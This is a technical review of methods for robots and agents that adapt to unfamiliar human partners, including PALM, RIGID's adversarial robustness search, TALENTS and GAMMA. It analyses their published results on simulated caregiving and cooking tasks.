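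PALM trains all its components together because the code and the policy depend on each other. If the robot waves its tool in the air, everyone responds the same way, so the encoder has little information to distinguish one person from another. As the robot improves, people with different itches start to react differently, and their codes can become more distinct.

PALM's training therefore uses reward labels and hidden goals throughout, and they are absent only at deployment. The PPO loss uses the reward directly. The reward also shaped the expert whose actions the robot copies and the simulated people whose movements are the targets in the prediction task. Only the prediction loss could be computed on a real patient.

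| Quantity | Use in simulation | With a new person |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movements | Input to the encoder, target for the decoder | Available |
| Task reward | Trains the simulated people, the expert and the robot | Absent |
| Location of the itch | Input to the simulated people and the expert, and to the reward formula | Known only to the person |
| Expert's action | Target for imitation | Absent |

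### Adapting to a new person

A new patient may move unlike anyone in the simulated population, and the encoder may then give them a misleading code. Ideally, the robot would reduce the distance $\|\mathcal{E}(\tau) - z^*\|^2$ between that code and the correct one, $z^*$, but $z^*$ is unknown, so PALM instead lowers the prediction loss on the patient's own movements.

The robot first assists the patient, who is also simulated, as usual for 25 episodes. These total 2,500 steps, which He and colleagues count as 150 seconds. The robot then takes one to five gradient steps on the prediction loss, including the KL term, at a learning rate of 0.0001, and keeps the version with the lowest loss. The policy does not change. He and colleagues chose these settings by trying the procedure on people from the training population, with separate episodes to check for overfitting.

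The paper gives two versions of the update. In the main text, the gradient steps change both the encoder and the decoder. The appendix's pseudocode changes only the weights $\theta$, which belong to the encoder in the main text, although the pseudocode for training uses the same letter for the decoder. Someone rebuilding PALM therefore has to choose which to update. Updating only the decoder would not help the patient, since the policy never uses the decoder. Updating only the encoder keeps the decoder's mapping from codes to predictions fixed, so predictions can improve only if the patient's code changes. If both are updated, some of the improvement may come from the decoder instead of the code, or the encoder and decoder may start using codes in a new way while the policy still responds to them in the old way. This drift is probably slight, since the update takes at most five small steps.

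### What predicting the next action leaves out

He and colleagues' central argument, that a robot able to predict a person's next action has extracted sufficient information about the human policy, is too strong if taken literally. A human policy gives an action for every situation, but the loss measures only the prediction for the current one. Because the decoder receives only the code, an encoder could achieve the lowest possible squared error by storing the expected next movement and nothing else about the person.

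Squared error also trains the model to predict only the average action. If one patient holds still and another's arm jerks left or right with equal probability, the best prediction for both is no movement, so the prediction loss doesn't train the encoder to tell them apart. ToMnet predicted a probability for each possible action, so it would have separated them.

How much information is enough depends on what it is for, and for acting well there is an exact test. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, call a summary $\sigma(h)$ of the history $h$ an information state if it meets two conditions. It has to predict the reward of any action $a$ as well as the full history does,

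$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid h, a] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid \sigma(h), a],$$

and it has to predict its own next value as well as the full history does. They prove that a policy which sees only such a summary can earn as much as the best policy that sees everything.

PALM's summary is the pair of observation and code, and the prediction loss measures neither condition for an information state. A summary doesn't need to predict movement to be an information state. Subramanian and colleagues describe a system with two independent parts, only one of which affects the reward. A summary that tracks only that part is an information state, though it cannot predict what the other part will do. For a scratching robot, a person's tremor could be much like the part that doesn't affect the reward.

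Predicting one step ahead is also not enough. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a source that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random 0 or 1. An observer who joins partway and sees 0 then 1 knows that the random digit comes next. An observer who sees 1 then 0 can't tell which digit was random. Both observers give the next digit a 50% chance of being 0. But the first is certain that the digit after that will be 0, while the second gives this only a 25% chance. Similarly, two patients could both be about to lower the forearm, but one would then turn the wrist and the other would lift the elbow.

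There is some evidence that next-step training keeps such differences anyway. Shai and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, only to predict the next symbol. In a process with 36 belief states, distances between the network's internal states closely followed the distances between the correct beliefs ($R^2$ of 0.95) but only loosely followed the distances between next-symbol predictions ($R^2$ of 0.31). More recently, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) recovered beliefs about 40 hidden processes from the internal activity of Qwen3.5-9B, a language model.

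This helps PALM less than it might seem to, because PALM's code feeds only one prediction before the encoder starts again. In a transformer, the internal states at one position also feed predictions at later positions, so training favours preserving a difference that will matter two steps later. Shai and colleagues also found the full set of beliefs only by combining all the layers, because the last layer before the output had lost some of the distinctions. PALM's code sits in a similar place, just before the decoder.

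The better defence of PALM is that its code doesn't depend on prediction alone. The PPO and imitation losses also pass through the encoder, so if an itchy wrist and an itchy shoulder call for different help, training has a reason to give them different codes. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, analyse this kind of combination, in which an encoder learns from reward and has a prediction task on the side. Suppose the code $z$ gives the correct long-run value $Q(z,a)$ of every action and also predicts the next code $z'$. The immediate reward then follows by subtraction:

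$$R(z,a) = Q(z,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(z',a')\big],$$

where $\gamma$ discounts future reward. If an action is worth 10 in total and the discounted value of what follows is 9.2, the reward now must be 0.8. Such a code satisfies both of Subramanian and colleagues' conditions without a separate network for predicting reward. Prediction alone guarantees far less. Ni and colleagues point out that a code which never changes predicts its own next value perfectly.

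PALM does not meet the theorem's assumptions, because it predicts the person's next movement rather than the next code, and no real training run reaches the correct values. Still, the result suggests that the code is useful largely because of the losses tied to reward. This fits one of He and colleagues' tests, in which removing the prediction loss changed the scores for itch scratching only slightly. The result also exposes a weakness in test-time adaptation, which uses only the prediction loss. Only the small number of adaptation steps then keeps the encoder from using its four numbers to describe the patient's tremor.

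A simulator would allow a more direct target. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2023), in *Informed POMDP*, train summaries to predict the reward together with extra information available only during training, which here could be the location of the itch. They prove that such a summary is sufficient for acting well, provided the robot can update it step by step. In their experiments, this sped up learning in many environments but hurt in a few. At deployment, PALM would be unable to check its predictions of the itch, because the location of a real patient's itch stays unknown. The person's next movement is a less relevant target, but the robot can always check that prediction a moment later.

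### When four steps are enough

Even a perfect encoder can use only what is in its window. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (Efroni, Jin and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition under which a short window is enough. A problem is $m$-step decodable if the last $m$ observations, with the actions between them, always determine the hidden state. In the paper's example, one camera image shows where a robot is but not how fast it is moving, while a few recent images show both. In such a problem, some policy that uses only those $m$ steps is as good as any policy with a complete memory. PALM's window of four observations corresponds to $m = 4$.

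The simplest task in He and colleagues' paper shows the condition both holding and failing. A robot arm has to push a simulated person, represented by a point on a plane, to a target that only the person knows. Once the robot touches them, the person pushes back at a right angle to the target's direction, with a strength that varies from person to person. If the push points north, the target lies to the east. One reading of this force is enough to work out both the target's direction and the person's strength. Before contact, everyone behaves identically, so no window would be long enough to help. If the robot loses contact for more than four steps, the reading drops out of the window, and PALM has to infer the direction and strength again, whereas a longer memory would have retained them.

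Itch scratching is harder to classify. A person who holds their forearm out to the tool provides evidence in every observation for as long as the arm stays there. If the movements are faint or unreliable, though, the robot has to combine evidence from many of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people with an itchy wrist move left 60% of the time, people with an itchy shoulder move left 40% of the time, and the robot starts out undecided. Each move to the left multiplies the odds of a wrist itch by 1.5. Even if the window could hold four moves, the robot could be at most 84% confident of a wrist itch (odds of about 5 to 1), and only if all four were to the left. Over 40 moves, someone with an itchy wrist would typically move left 24 times and right 16 times, so a robot that remembered every move would reach 96%.

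The four-step window is also very short. It covers about a quarter of a second if the 150 seconds that He and colleagues give for 2,500 steps is also the time that passes for the patient. Much of what a carer would notice, such as a person turning the same way each time the tool comes near the elbow, takes longer than that. Test-time adaptation partly makes up for this because its gradient steps draw on all 25 episodes. Those steps update the encoder's weights, which can change how it processes each later window.

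Lengthening the window could greatly increase the amount of experience needed for learning. Efroni and colleagues prove that in the worst case this amount grows at least as fast as $A^m$, where $A$ is the number of possible actions and $m$ is the number of steps in the window. With ten actions, going from four steps to eight raises that factor from 10,000 to 100 million. The bound applies to learning by trial and error, and PALM's expert makes the task easier, so a longer window might well be practical. But it would still give the encoder more irrelevant movement to sort through.

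### When different needs look the same

Two patients may itch on opposite sides of the same wrist and both respond by raising the forearm. If the rest of their behaviour also matches, they have identical windows and therefore identical codes. A longer window or a better loss cannot fix this, because the data doesn't show which side itches.

The way He and colleagues create their simulated people probably makes such cases more common. In a bathing task, where the robot has to wash one patch of the forearm, the person and robot both know where the patch is while they learn together. Only the later robot has to work without that knowledge. The simulated person therefore learns movements that help with the washing, and any information these carry about the patch's location is a by-product. The person has no incentive to point to the patch, unlike the person in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues'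 paperclip example, who did better by choosing an action that taught the robot something. A real patient who sees the tool heading for the wrong place would probably try to redirect it.

When a person's behaviour leaves their need unclear, a good assistant can act to find out more, for instance by touching the forearm lightly and watching the response. PALM's expert never demonstrates this because it sees the hidden state and is never unsure. Lambrechts and colleagues note that imitating such an expert is known to produce suboptimal policies, since good behaviour under uncertainty may include actions that reduce it. Squared error also pushes an uncertain robot towards the average of the expert's possible actions. Suppose the tool hovers over the elbow and the robot considers the wrist and the shoulder equally likely to be itching. The expert would move one way for the wrist and the opposite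 way for the shoulder, so the action with the smallest expected imitation error is to stay over the elbow, where there is no itch. Of PALM's three losses, only PPO can reward a brief test of the person's reaction, because a test that takes a few steps can lead to higher reward later in the episode.

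## How well PALM worked in simulated caregiving

He et al. tested PALM on three simulated tasks to measure how much reward the robot earns with people unlike those it trained with. In each task, they held back a quarter of the possible goals during training and used simulated people with those goals as the out-of-distribution humans.

### Three tasks with a quarter held back

In the reaching task, the hidden target is always 90 degrees clockwise from the direction of the person's push. The 36 training people had targets spread over three quarters of a circle, and the 12 test people had targets in the remaining quarter. The strength of the push ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in both groups. A robot that had learned to turn the push clockwise by 90 degrees would do as well in the test quarter as in the other three, but a robot that had only learned what to do for each training direction would not.

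In itch scratching, the person can move ten joints in the right arm and upper chest. He and colleagues divided the arm into four equal portions, trained the robot with people who itched in three of them and tested it with people who itched in the fourth. They did this with three populations of increasing difficulty:

- In the line population, all the itches lie in a line-shaped region.
- In the whole-arm population, they can be anywhere on the arm.
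- The mixed population adds three activity levels, which come from the three penalties on effort, and includes people trained from two random seeds at each level.

Training used 36 simulated people per activity level, 12 for each portion of the arm where the itch could be. Each person had a single itch that stayed in one place, whereas in the later *DynaMITE-RL* the itch moves gradually along the arm.

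In the bathing task, the person lies on a tilted bed and a robot on the nightstand has to wash the hidden patch of forearm. The patch is 10 cm long and reaches 150 degrees around the arm. The reward depends on how many points of the patch the robot touches with some pressure. He and colleagues held back a quarter of the forearm's length, trained the robot with 18 people and tested it with 6.

These are fairly mild tests of generalisation. The test people were produced by the same training procedure as the training population, so they differ from it only in where they need help and how they move as a result. A real patient would differ in many more ways.

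### The rival methods

The simplest baseline is a recurrent network that summarizes the same history and passes the summary to the policy, with no prediction task. A feed-forward version takes the concatenated recent steps as input.

RMA (Rapid Motor Adaptation) was designed to help walking robots cope with changes in conditions such as friction or payload. In the first phase of training, a network turns the true values of these conditions into a code, and the policy learns to use it. In the second, a recurrent network learns to estimate the code from recent history, because the true values aren't available when the robot is in use. Patients have no standard set of measurements comparable to friction or payload, so He and colleagues tried two substitutes. One version of RMA received the position of the itch, plus the activity level where that varied. The other received an arbitrary label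 for each training person.

For LILI and RILI, He and colleagues kept PALM's general approach but changed what the decoder predicts. LILI's decoder predicts the next state and the reward, while RILI's predicts only the reward. Neither method could adapt to new people, because new people supply no rewards.

### Rewards with familiar and new people

He and colleagues scale the scores so that 1 matches an oracle, apparently a robot that knows the hidden goal. The table compares PALM, before test-time adaptation, with the recurrent network. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three training runs with different random seeds.

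| Task | PALM, familiar people | PALM, new people | Recurrent network, familiar people | Recurrent network, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.72 ± 0.02 | 0.38 ± 0.10 | 0.62 ± 0.02 | 0.27 ± 0.09 |
| Scratching, line | 0.75 ± 0.01 | 0.48 ± 0.08 | 0.79 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.08 |
| Scratching, whole arm | 0.58 ± 0.02 | 0.49 ± 0.02 | 0.44 ± 0.01 | 0.40 ± 0.02 |
| Scratching, mixed | 0.34 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.01 | 0.18 ± 0.01 | 0.16 ± 0.01 |

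With new people, PALM scored higher in every row. The reaching result, 0.38 against 0.27, is the least certain of the four. With three runs each, the difference of 0.11 has a standard error of about 0.08, so it could easily be due to chance. The scratching results are firmer. In the line population, the recurrent network scored slightly higher than PALM with familiar people but lost two thirds of its score with new ones, which looks like memorisation.

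The absolute scores are less encouraging. PALM lost almost half its reward in the missing quarter of the reaching task, even though the same rule applies there. In the mixed population, which is closest to real-world variety, it earned only about a third of the oracle's reward with the people it had trained with.

He and colleagues also tried a variational network that forms a code at every step of the history instead of only at the end. In the whole-arm population, it scored 0.70 with familiar people, against 0.58 for PALM, but only 0.31 with new people, against PALM's 0.49. Anyone choosing between the two by their results on the training population would therefore have picked the one that did worse with new people.

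The paper reports the scores of RMA, LILI and RILI only in bar charts. In the charts for reaching and scratching, PALM scores higher than all three with new people. Of the methods compared with PALM, RILI and the feed-forward network generalised best in the line population, but they did worse as the populations became more varied.

PALM also led with new people in the bathing task, but by a smaller margin. According to He and colleagues, the task may need little inference, because a robot that just keeps touching the forearm can do well if the person turns their arm to bring the patch under the sponge.

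### A ring of codes

He and colleagues also examined the codes themselves. They trained PALM on reaching partners with targets in every direction and plotted the codes in two dimensions. Since the targets lie on a circle, good codes should form a ring, with people who have nearby targets close together on it. A small blob should also appear in the middle for the moments before contact, when everyone behaves the same. PALM never received the target's direction, but its codes did form a ring. The shape depended on the weight of the KL term, and $c_{\text{KL}} = 0.1$ came closest to the ideal.

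Training PALM with a quarter of the directions missing left a gap in the ring. Without a KL term, the new people's codes fitted poorly into this gap. With a weight of 0.1, the KL term worked as intended, making the codes vary more smoothly and bringing the new people nearer the missing arc. Test-time adaptation filled in more of the arc.

None of the other methods produced a ring. For RMA, He and colleagues suggest that the hand-made labels contain no information about how people behave. Arbitrary labels are indeed all equally different from one another, so RMA can't tell from them that two people with neighbouring targets are alike. For LILI and RILI, He and colleagues blame the ambiguity of reward. A low reward may mean that the target is far away, but it doesn't indicate the direction.

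The ring is weaker evidence for PALM than it looks, because PALM predicts pushes in this task. If everyone's pushes are drawn as arrows from one point, the tips also form a ring, with "no push yet" in the centre. A code that represented only the expected push would have the same shape. In reaching, the next action fully reveals the goal, which is true of few caregiving tasks.

PALM's results were less clear for scratching, which is a harder task. In the line population, its codes formed two clusters, and the new people's codes fell within the cluster for the upper arm, where He and colleagues think they belong. RMA's codes also separated the training people, but its codes for the new people fell in the wrong place.

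### Removing one part at a time

To find out which parts of PALM matter, He and colleagues removed them one at a time and again measured the reward with new people.

| Version | Reaching | Scratching, line | Scratching, whole arm | Scratching, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PALM with test-time adaptation | 0.43 ± 0.13 | 0.51 ± 0.08 | 0.50 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.02 |
| PALM without adaptation | 0.38 ± 0.10 | 0.48 ± 0.08 | 0.49 ± 0.02 | 0.26 ± 0.01 |
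| No prediction loss | 0.30 ± 0.05 | 0.50 ± 0.08 | 0.45 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.01 |
| No KL term | 0.32 ± 0.08 | 0.47 ± 0.04 | 0.46 ± 0.01 | 0.23 ± 0.02 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.24 ± 0.04 | 0.21 ± 0.06 | 0.15 ± 0.07 | 0.11 ± 0.05 |

Freezing the encoder reduced performance by far the most, lowering the score from 0.38 to 0.24 in reaching and from 0.26 to 0.11 in the mixed population. In this version, He and colleagues first trained the encoder on recordings of the expert robots, then kept it fixed while they trained the policy.

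There are two likely reasons for this. First, the expert has access to the itch's location and moves straight to it, so the robot's movement in the expert recordings reveals the goal. An encoder trained on them may learn to rely on that clue, which disappears once a robot without access to the goal takes over. Second, the imitation and reward losses no longer shape the code. If the frozen encoder learned from the prediction loss alone, as seems likely, this row is the paper's closest test of next-action prediction by itself, and it has the lowest scores. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but training an encoder on the new robot's own episodes and then freezing it would have.

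Removing the prediction loss mattered much less. In reaching, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.30, a smaller drop than the spread across PALM's runs. It fell by 0.01 in the mixed population and rose from 0.48 to 0.50 in the line population. The paper reports that the prediction loss helped in every scratching setting, but this is true only if PALM also uses test-time adaptation, which raises its line-population score to 0.51. The clearest sign of a benefit is in the whole-arm population, where the score was 0.49 with the loss and 0.45 without it.

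Without its prediction loss, PALM kept most of its lead over the recurrent network in the line and mixed populations. It scored 0.50 to the network's 0.25 in the line population, and 0.25 to 0.16 in the mixed population. One possible source of this remaining lead is that PALM's policy receives the current observation directly as well as the code, while the recurrent network's policy receives only the summary. In reaching, however, removing the prediction loss eliminated most of the lead.

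The KL term also helped only a little. He and colleagues say it helped somewhat in the mixed population and not in the other two, but the difference was 0.03 in both the mixed and the whole-arm populations. In reaching, where the plots of the codes looked much better with the KL term, the gain was 0.06, again less than the spread.

Test-time adaptation improved the average score in all four columns, by between 0.01 and 0.05. Most of these gains are also smaller than the spread. However, adaptation starts from an already trained network, so comparing each run before and after adaptation would be more reliable than comparing averages. The paper doesn't report the individual runs, but if all three improved in every column, the evidence for adaptation would be stronger than it appears from the table.

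### Searching for natural movements that make the robot fail

He and colleagues acknowledge that PALM works best with people similar to those in its training population, and that it would probably fail with someone who deliberately worked against it, because it has no safety policy to fall back on. A year later, four of PALM's five creators introduced RIGID, a method for finding such failures, in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023).

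RIGID trains a simulated person to move naturally while making the robot fail. The movements need to be natural because almost any robot fails if the person does something bizarre. On the web page for *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, one simulated person makes the robot fail by hiding the itchy arm, which few patients would do. Another jerks the arm slightly, and the robot flails and spins.

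The search starts from a robot policy $\pi_R$ and the ordinary simulated person $\pi_H$, and looks for a new person who maximises

$$-R(\pi_R, \pi'_H) - \lambda\, D(\pi'_H \,\|\, \pi_H).$$

The first term rewards the new person for lowering the robot's reward. The second term contains $D$, which measures how much their movements differ from the original person's, and $\lambda$, which sets how much that difference counts. A second network, the discriminator, estimates $D$ by learning to tell the two people's movements apart. With $\lambda = 0$, the new person tries only to lower the robot's reward, and with a very large $\lambda$ they behave like the original person.

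The team repeated the search for many values of $\lambda$, which took 54 training runs for each robot policy. They plotted each resulting person on a chart by naturalness, which is the share of the person's movements that the discriminator attributes to the original, and by how badly the robot did, on a scale from 0 to 1. The outermost points form a frontier, and the area beneath it is the robot's failure score. A small area means that only very unnatural movements make the robot fail badly.

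They then compared four ways of training a scratching robot. The robot succeeded if it kept up useful contact with the itch for 25 time steps when assisting people who moved normally.

| Training method | Failure area (lower is better) | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.630 | 100% |
| Ordinary training with three varied human policies | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM | 0.668 | 95% |
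| Ordinary training plus failures found by RIGID | 0.473 | 100% |

PALM did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on both measures. The paper's claim that the existing robustness methods improve on ordinary reinforcement learning in failure area holds for the method with three human policies but not for PALM.

The comparison is uneven because the ordinary robot trained with the person from whom the search started, whose itch could be at only two points on the arm. PALM trained with itches anywhere, so it had more to learn, which may explain the missing 5% of successes. The gap between 0.630 and 0.668 could also be noise, since two ordinary policies trained with different random seeds had visibly different frontiers. Still, PALM was built to cope with unfamiliar behaviour, and this test gives no sign that it does so better than a robot without a code.

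The best result came from adding the failures to the training population. The team picked out the most damaging of the fairly natural movements, mixed them in at a rate of 15% and resumed training the ordinary robot. The improvement to 0.473 somewhat overstates the benefit, because the final test uses the same kind of search that supplied the extra training examples. But it suggests that the choice of simulated people matters at least as much as how the robot summarises them.

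RIGID's discriminator evaluates each moment separately, so a sequence of ordinary poses in a strange order can pass as natural. This matters particularly for PALM because its encoder processes sequences, and nobody has tested how it responds to natural-looking ones designed to mislead it.

### Tests with people

He and colleagues checked RIGID against human behaviour in virtual reality. Eight people new to the system watched three successful episodes, then made similar movements in their own way while the robot tried to scratch the itch. A member of the team also tried to make the robot collide with them. Everyone's behaviour fell below the frontier, meaning that RIGID had already found movements that were as natural and did more harm. The team member found one of the two robots easier to make fail, by stretching out an arm until the robot began to spin, and that robot also had the larger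 failure area.

Both robots in this study used ordinary policies rather than PALM. The eight users' sessions are therefore evidence about RIGID as a measuring tool, but they don't show how PALM would behave with a person.

Three smaller studies checked the two axes of the chart. Fifteen people compared the movements of RIGID's simulated people with headset users' movements that had similar naturalness scores, and saw no large difference. Two groups of five then rated 30 pairs of episodes each, and their judgements of danger and naturalness broadly matched RIGID's scores. However, the naturalness score measures resemblance to a simulated person and uses no recordings of patients.

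A later paper, *Assistax* (2025), reports a much larger test with new simulated partners than PALM's own. It trained a robot with only five partners, chosen because they cared most about the tool's speed, and tested it with 625 others. The robot's reward dropped sharply, almost entirely because it failed to adjust to the new partners' preferences. Those preferences were included in its observations, so it didn't need to infer them, but it had never learned how to act on them. PALM could fail in the same way even with a perfect encoder, because test-time adaptation can correct a new person's code but doesn't change the policy. In *Assistax*, the drop was considerably smaller when the robot trained with more partners or with a random selection of them.

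*GenPHRI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has since tested similar tasks with real people. Robots trained entirely in simulation washed the backs and legs of 12 volunteers and scratched their forearms, reaching 80% of the targets in washing and 79% in scratching. The robots were given a written description of the task in advance, so they didn't have to work out where anyone itched. When the volunteers moved their arm once during the scratching, the robots reached only 63% of the targets, although in simulation they had reached 92% with or without movement. They had trained only with simulated people who kept still. PALM's training includes people who move, but they are also only simulated.

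## TALENTS: sorting cooking partners into learned strategy types

Much like PALM, TALENTS (Team Adaptation via Latent No-regret Strategies) combines a variational autoencoder that predicts a partner's actions with a policy that uses those predictions. Its setting is a cooking game, so people can easily take the partner's place. Li, Shi and colleagues first described it in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, presented at a workshop in July 2025. The results below come from the full version, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, which followed in November.

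### A kitchen as a test bed

In the research version of the video game Overcooked, two players share a small kitchen and a single score. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and serve the soup for 20 points. At each step a player can move one square, stay put, or use whatever is in front of them.

Researchers use Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination, in which a helper works with a partner it has never practiced with. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Patrick Zhang, Yancheng Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 papers that use the game for this purpose. A helper that trains only with copies of itself tends to develop its own habits, such as always walking clockwise, and then blocks a partner who goes the other way. The usual remedy is to train the helper with varied simulated partners.

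The kitchen layout determines how much the players depend on each other. In Counter Circuit, they can carry food around a ring or pass it across the counter. Forced Coordination puts the ingredients and dishes on one side and the pots and serving hatch on the other, so neither player can make soup alone.

The TALENTS team made the game harder by adding a second recipe, a third cooking station, orders that expire and bonuses for fast delivery.

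### From recorded games to types

The team first needed games by partners with different styles. In the main version, 24 programs played these games, each with its own extra rewards and penalties. For example, a program might gain 20 points for washing a plate and lose 30 for chopping. They played 500 to 700 games of 2,400 steps, and the autoencoder learned from the recordings.

Its encoder turns 50 steps of a partner's behaviour into eight numbers. The decoder takes this code $z$ and the current observation $o_t$, and predicts the partner's next $H = 50$ actions. Training maximises

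$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log p(a_{t:t+H} \mid z, o_t)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL},$$

with $\beta$ rising from 0 to 0.05. This design avoids two weaknesses of PALM's predictor, because the decoder receives the state of the kitchen and looks well beyond the next action.

The team then sorted the codes into types with K-means, which assigns each code to the nearest of $K$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its codes, and repeats until nothing changes. To choose $K$, the team used the silhouette score, which is high when codes lie close to their own cluster and far from the nearest other cluster. In the layout called Open, the silhouette score was highest with 11 types. Helpers trained with 11 types also scored highest there, at 866, compared with 651 for a single type and 649 for 16. But the scores in between were erratic, and four types did worse than one.

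To train the helper, the program picks a partner type for each game, draws a code near the centre of that type, and uses the decoder to generate the partner's actions. The helper is given the type. Its network scores each of 27 possible actions, and a learned list of adjustments for that type raises some scores and lowers others. Adding 1 to an action's score multiplies its odds relative to any other action by about 2.7. The team also tried feeding the type into the network as an ordinary input, but the helper then behaved too similarly with different types.

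TALENTS uses reward labels to train the simulated partners and to train the helper on the cooking score. The autoencoder doesn't need them, and neither does the helper once it works with a new partner.

### Weighing the types instead of encoding the person

People differ from the programs in the training data, so the encoder can give them misleading codes. For this reason, TALENTS avoids the obvious way to handle a new partner, which is to encode their last 50 steps and give the code to the helper. PALM does roughly that before it adapts the encoder.

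Liang, Chen and colleagues had found a related problem in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024). A helper that received its partner's code as an input learned faster at first, but its performance later fell, which they attributed to overfitting the encoder.

TALENTS therefore drops the encoder after training and treats each type as a forecaster. It uses a method called fixed share:

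1. All $K$ types start with equal weight.
2. For each type, the decoder gives a probability to every action the partner might take next.
3. The helper acts as it learned to act with the type that has the most weight.
4. The partner acts. If type $c$ gave that action probability $p_c$, its loss is $-\log p_c$, and the program multiplies its weight by $e^{-\eta \cdot \text{loss}} = p_c^{\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
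5. Every type gives up a fraction $\alpha$ of its weight, the switching rate, and the program divides the total equally among all types.

Suppose there are three types with equal weights, a learning rate of 1 and a switching rate of 0.1. The partner picks up a plate, an action to which the types had given probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After step 4 the weights are also 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, because they started out equal. Step 5 keeps nine tenths of each and adds 0.1/3, or 0.033:

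$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.033 = 0.573, \quad 0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.033 = 0.303, \quad 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.033 = 0.123.$$

With a learning rate of 1 and no sharing, this is Bayes' rule, as in the example with the two coffee cups, but applied to types instead of goals. The sharing step matters when the partner changes strategy. Suppose 20 actions in a row are each twice as likely under the first type as under the second. Without sharing, the second type's weight falls to about a millionth of the first's, and the weights become equal again only after 20 actions that are each twice as likely under the second type. With a switching rate of 0.1, no type's weight can fall below 0.033, so five such actions are enough.

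The team used a learning rate of 0.2 and a switching rate of 0.4. With these settings, and ignoring the clipping the team also applied, the same plate would move the weights only to 0.37, 0.34 and 0.30. Even if the partner kept choosing actions with those three probabilities, the leading weight would level off at about 0.42, and two actions that favoured the second type just as strongly would then give that type the largest weight. TALENTS therefore never gives any one type a very high weight, but it can switch to a different type almost immediately.

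The decoder can also mispredict what an unfamiliar partner will do. But unlike direct encoding, TALENTS checks each prediction against the partner's next action and gives less weight to types that fit badly.

### What the regret bound guarantees

Fixed share comes with a mathematical guarantee about its regret, meaning how much more loss it builds up than the best choice of types in hindsight. That choice may switch types between $m$ stretches of the game. Over $T$ steps, with the best switching rate, the regret is at most of the order

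$$\sqrt{T\left(m \ln K + m \ln \tfrac{T}{m}\right)}.$$

For a 2,400-step game with 11 types and one change of strategy ($m = 2$), this comes to about 213, or 0.09 per step, times an unspecified constant. In a game four times as long, it would be about 0.05 per step. The average loss per step from not knowing the partner's type in advance therefore shrinks as the game gets longer, even if the partner tries to confuse the helper.

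The TALENTS paper overstates this bound when it concludes that, with a truly new partner, the helper does no worse than the best response to the closest strategy it knows. The loss measures how well the types predict actions, and a type can predict a partner's movements well but still lead the helper to give the wrong help. If no type resembles the partner, the closest one may still be useless. Also, the bound applies to a forecaster that mixes the types according to their weights, whereas TALENTS follows only the type with the most weight. Finally, the best switching rate for one change in 2,400 steps is roughly 1 in 2,400, far below 0.4. The bound is a good reason to try fixed share, but evidence that TALENTS helps people has to come from the game results.

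### GAMMA, the main rival

GAMMA (Generative Agent Modeling for Multi-agent Adaptation), which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2024, also trains a variational autoencoder on recorded games, but uses it only to create training partners. For each practice game, the program draws a random code and the decoder plays the partner that the code describes. The helper never receives the code or a type. It has a memory of the current game and must learn from experience how to respond to different partners.

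The decoder adds variety because it can also produce styles in between those of the 24 programs in the pool. Liang and colleagues tested this with 80 people, who played one-minute games in Counter Circuit and in a harder kitchen with onion and tomato soup. The table gives average team scores with and without GAMMA for four sources of training partners.

| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit, without | Counter Circuit, with | Two-soup kitchen, without | Two-soup kitchen, with |
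|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP: programs saved at several stages of training | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi: programs with incompatible habits | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| MEP: programs rewarded for variety | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Imitation of recorded human players | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |

GAMMA raised the average in seven of eight comparisons, although one of those gains, from 76 to 81, could be chance. The CoMeDi programs never learned to use tomatoes, so the decoder couldn't produce partners who did, and both helpers did badly in the two-soup kitchen. The best version, which combined MEP programs with a small set of human games, scored 91 and 93. It drew its random codes from around the average code of the human players.

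### Results with simulated partners

The TALENTS team compared TALENTS with GAMMA and a simpler "best response" helper that trained directly with the pool of programs. Each helper played with 12 new programs that had their own preferences. These are the scores, with standard errors, when the training pool was the 24 programs with preferences.

| Layout | TALENTS | GAMMA | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
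| Open | 842 ± 36 | 574 ± 53 | 470 ± 52 |
| Hallway | 643 ± 81 | 513 ± 34 | 454 ± 87 |
| Ring | 648 ± 17 | 388 ± 17 | 640 ± 28 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 ± 9 | 48 ± 3 | 79 ± 9 |

TALENTS had a clear lead in Open but practically tied with the simplest method in Ring. In Forced Coordination the best-response helper won, and it won again when the researchers repeated the test with two other training pools. They attribute this to the decoder's partners, many of which are unskilled or uncooperative. In a divided kitchen, a helper with such a partner scores almost no points and so has little to learn from. The training procedure made this worse by more often choosing partners with whom the helper scored badly.

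To test the sharing step, the researchers replaced the partner with a different program halfway through the game. A version of TALENTS without sharing kept classifying the new partner as the first partner's type and earned less in the second half.

A preliminary comparison added two other methods that model the partner. TALENTS averaged 606 across the layouts. E3T, which trains with a partner that mixes the helper's own policy with random moves, averaged 549, a difference of only about one and a half standard errors. E3T did far better than GAMMA, which scored 374, so it would have been a stronger baseline for the study with people.

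### The online study

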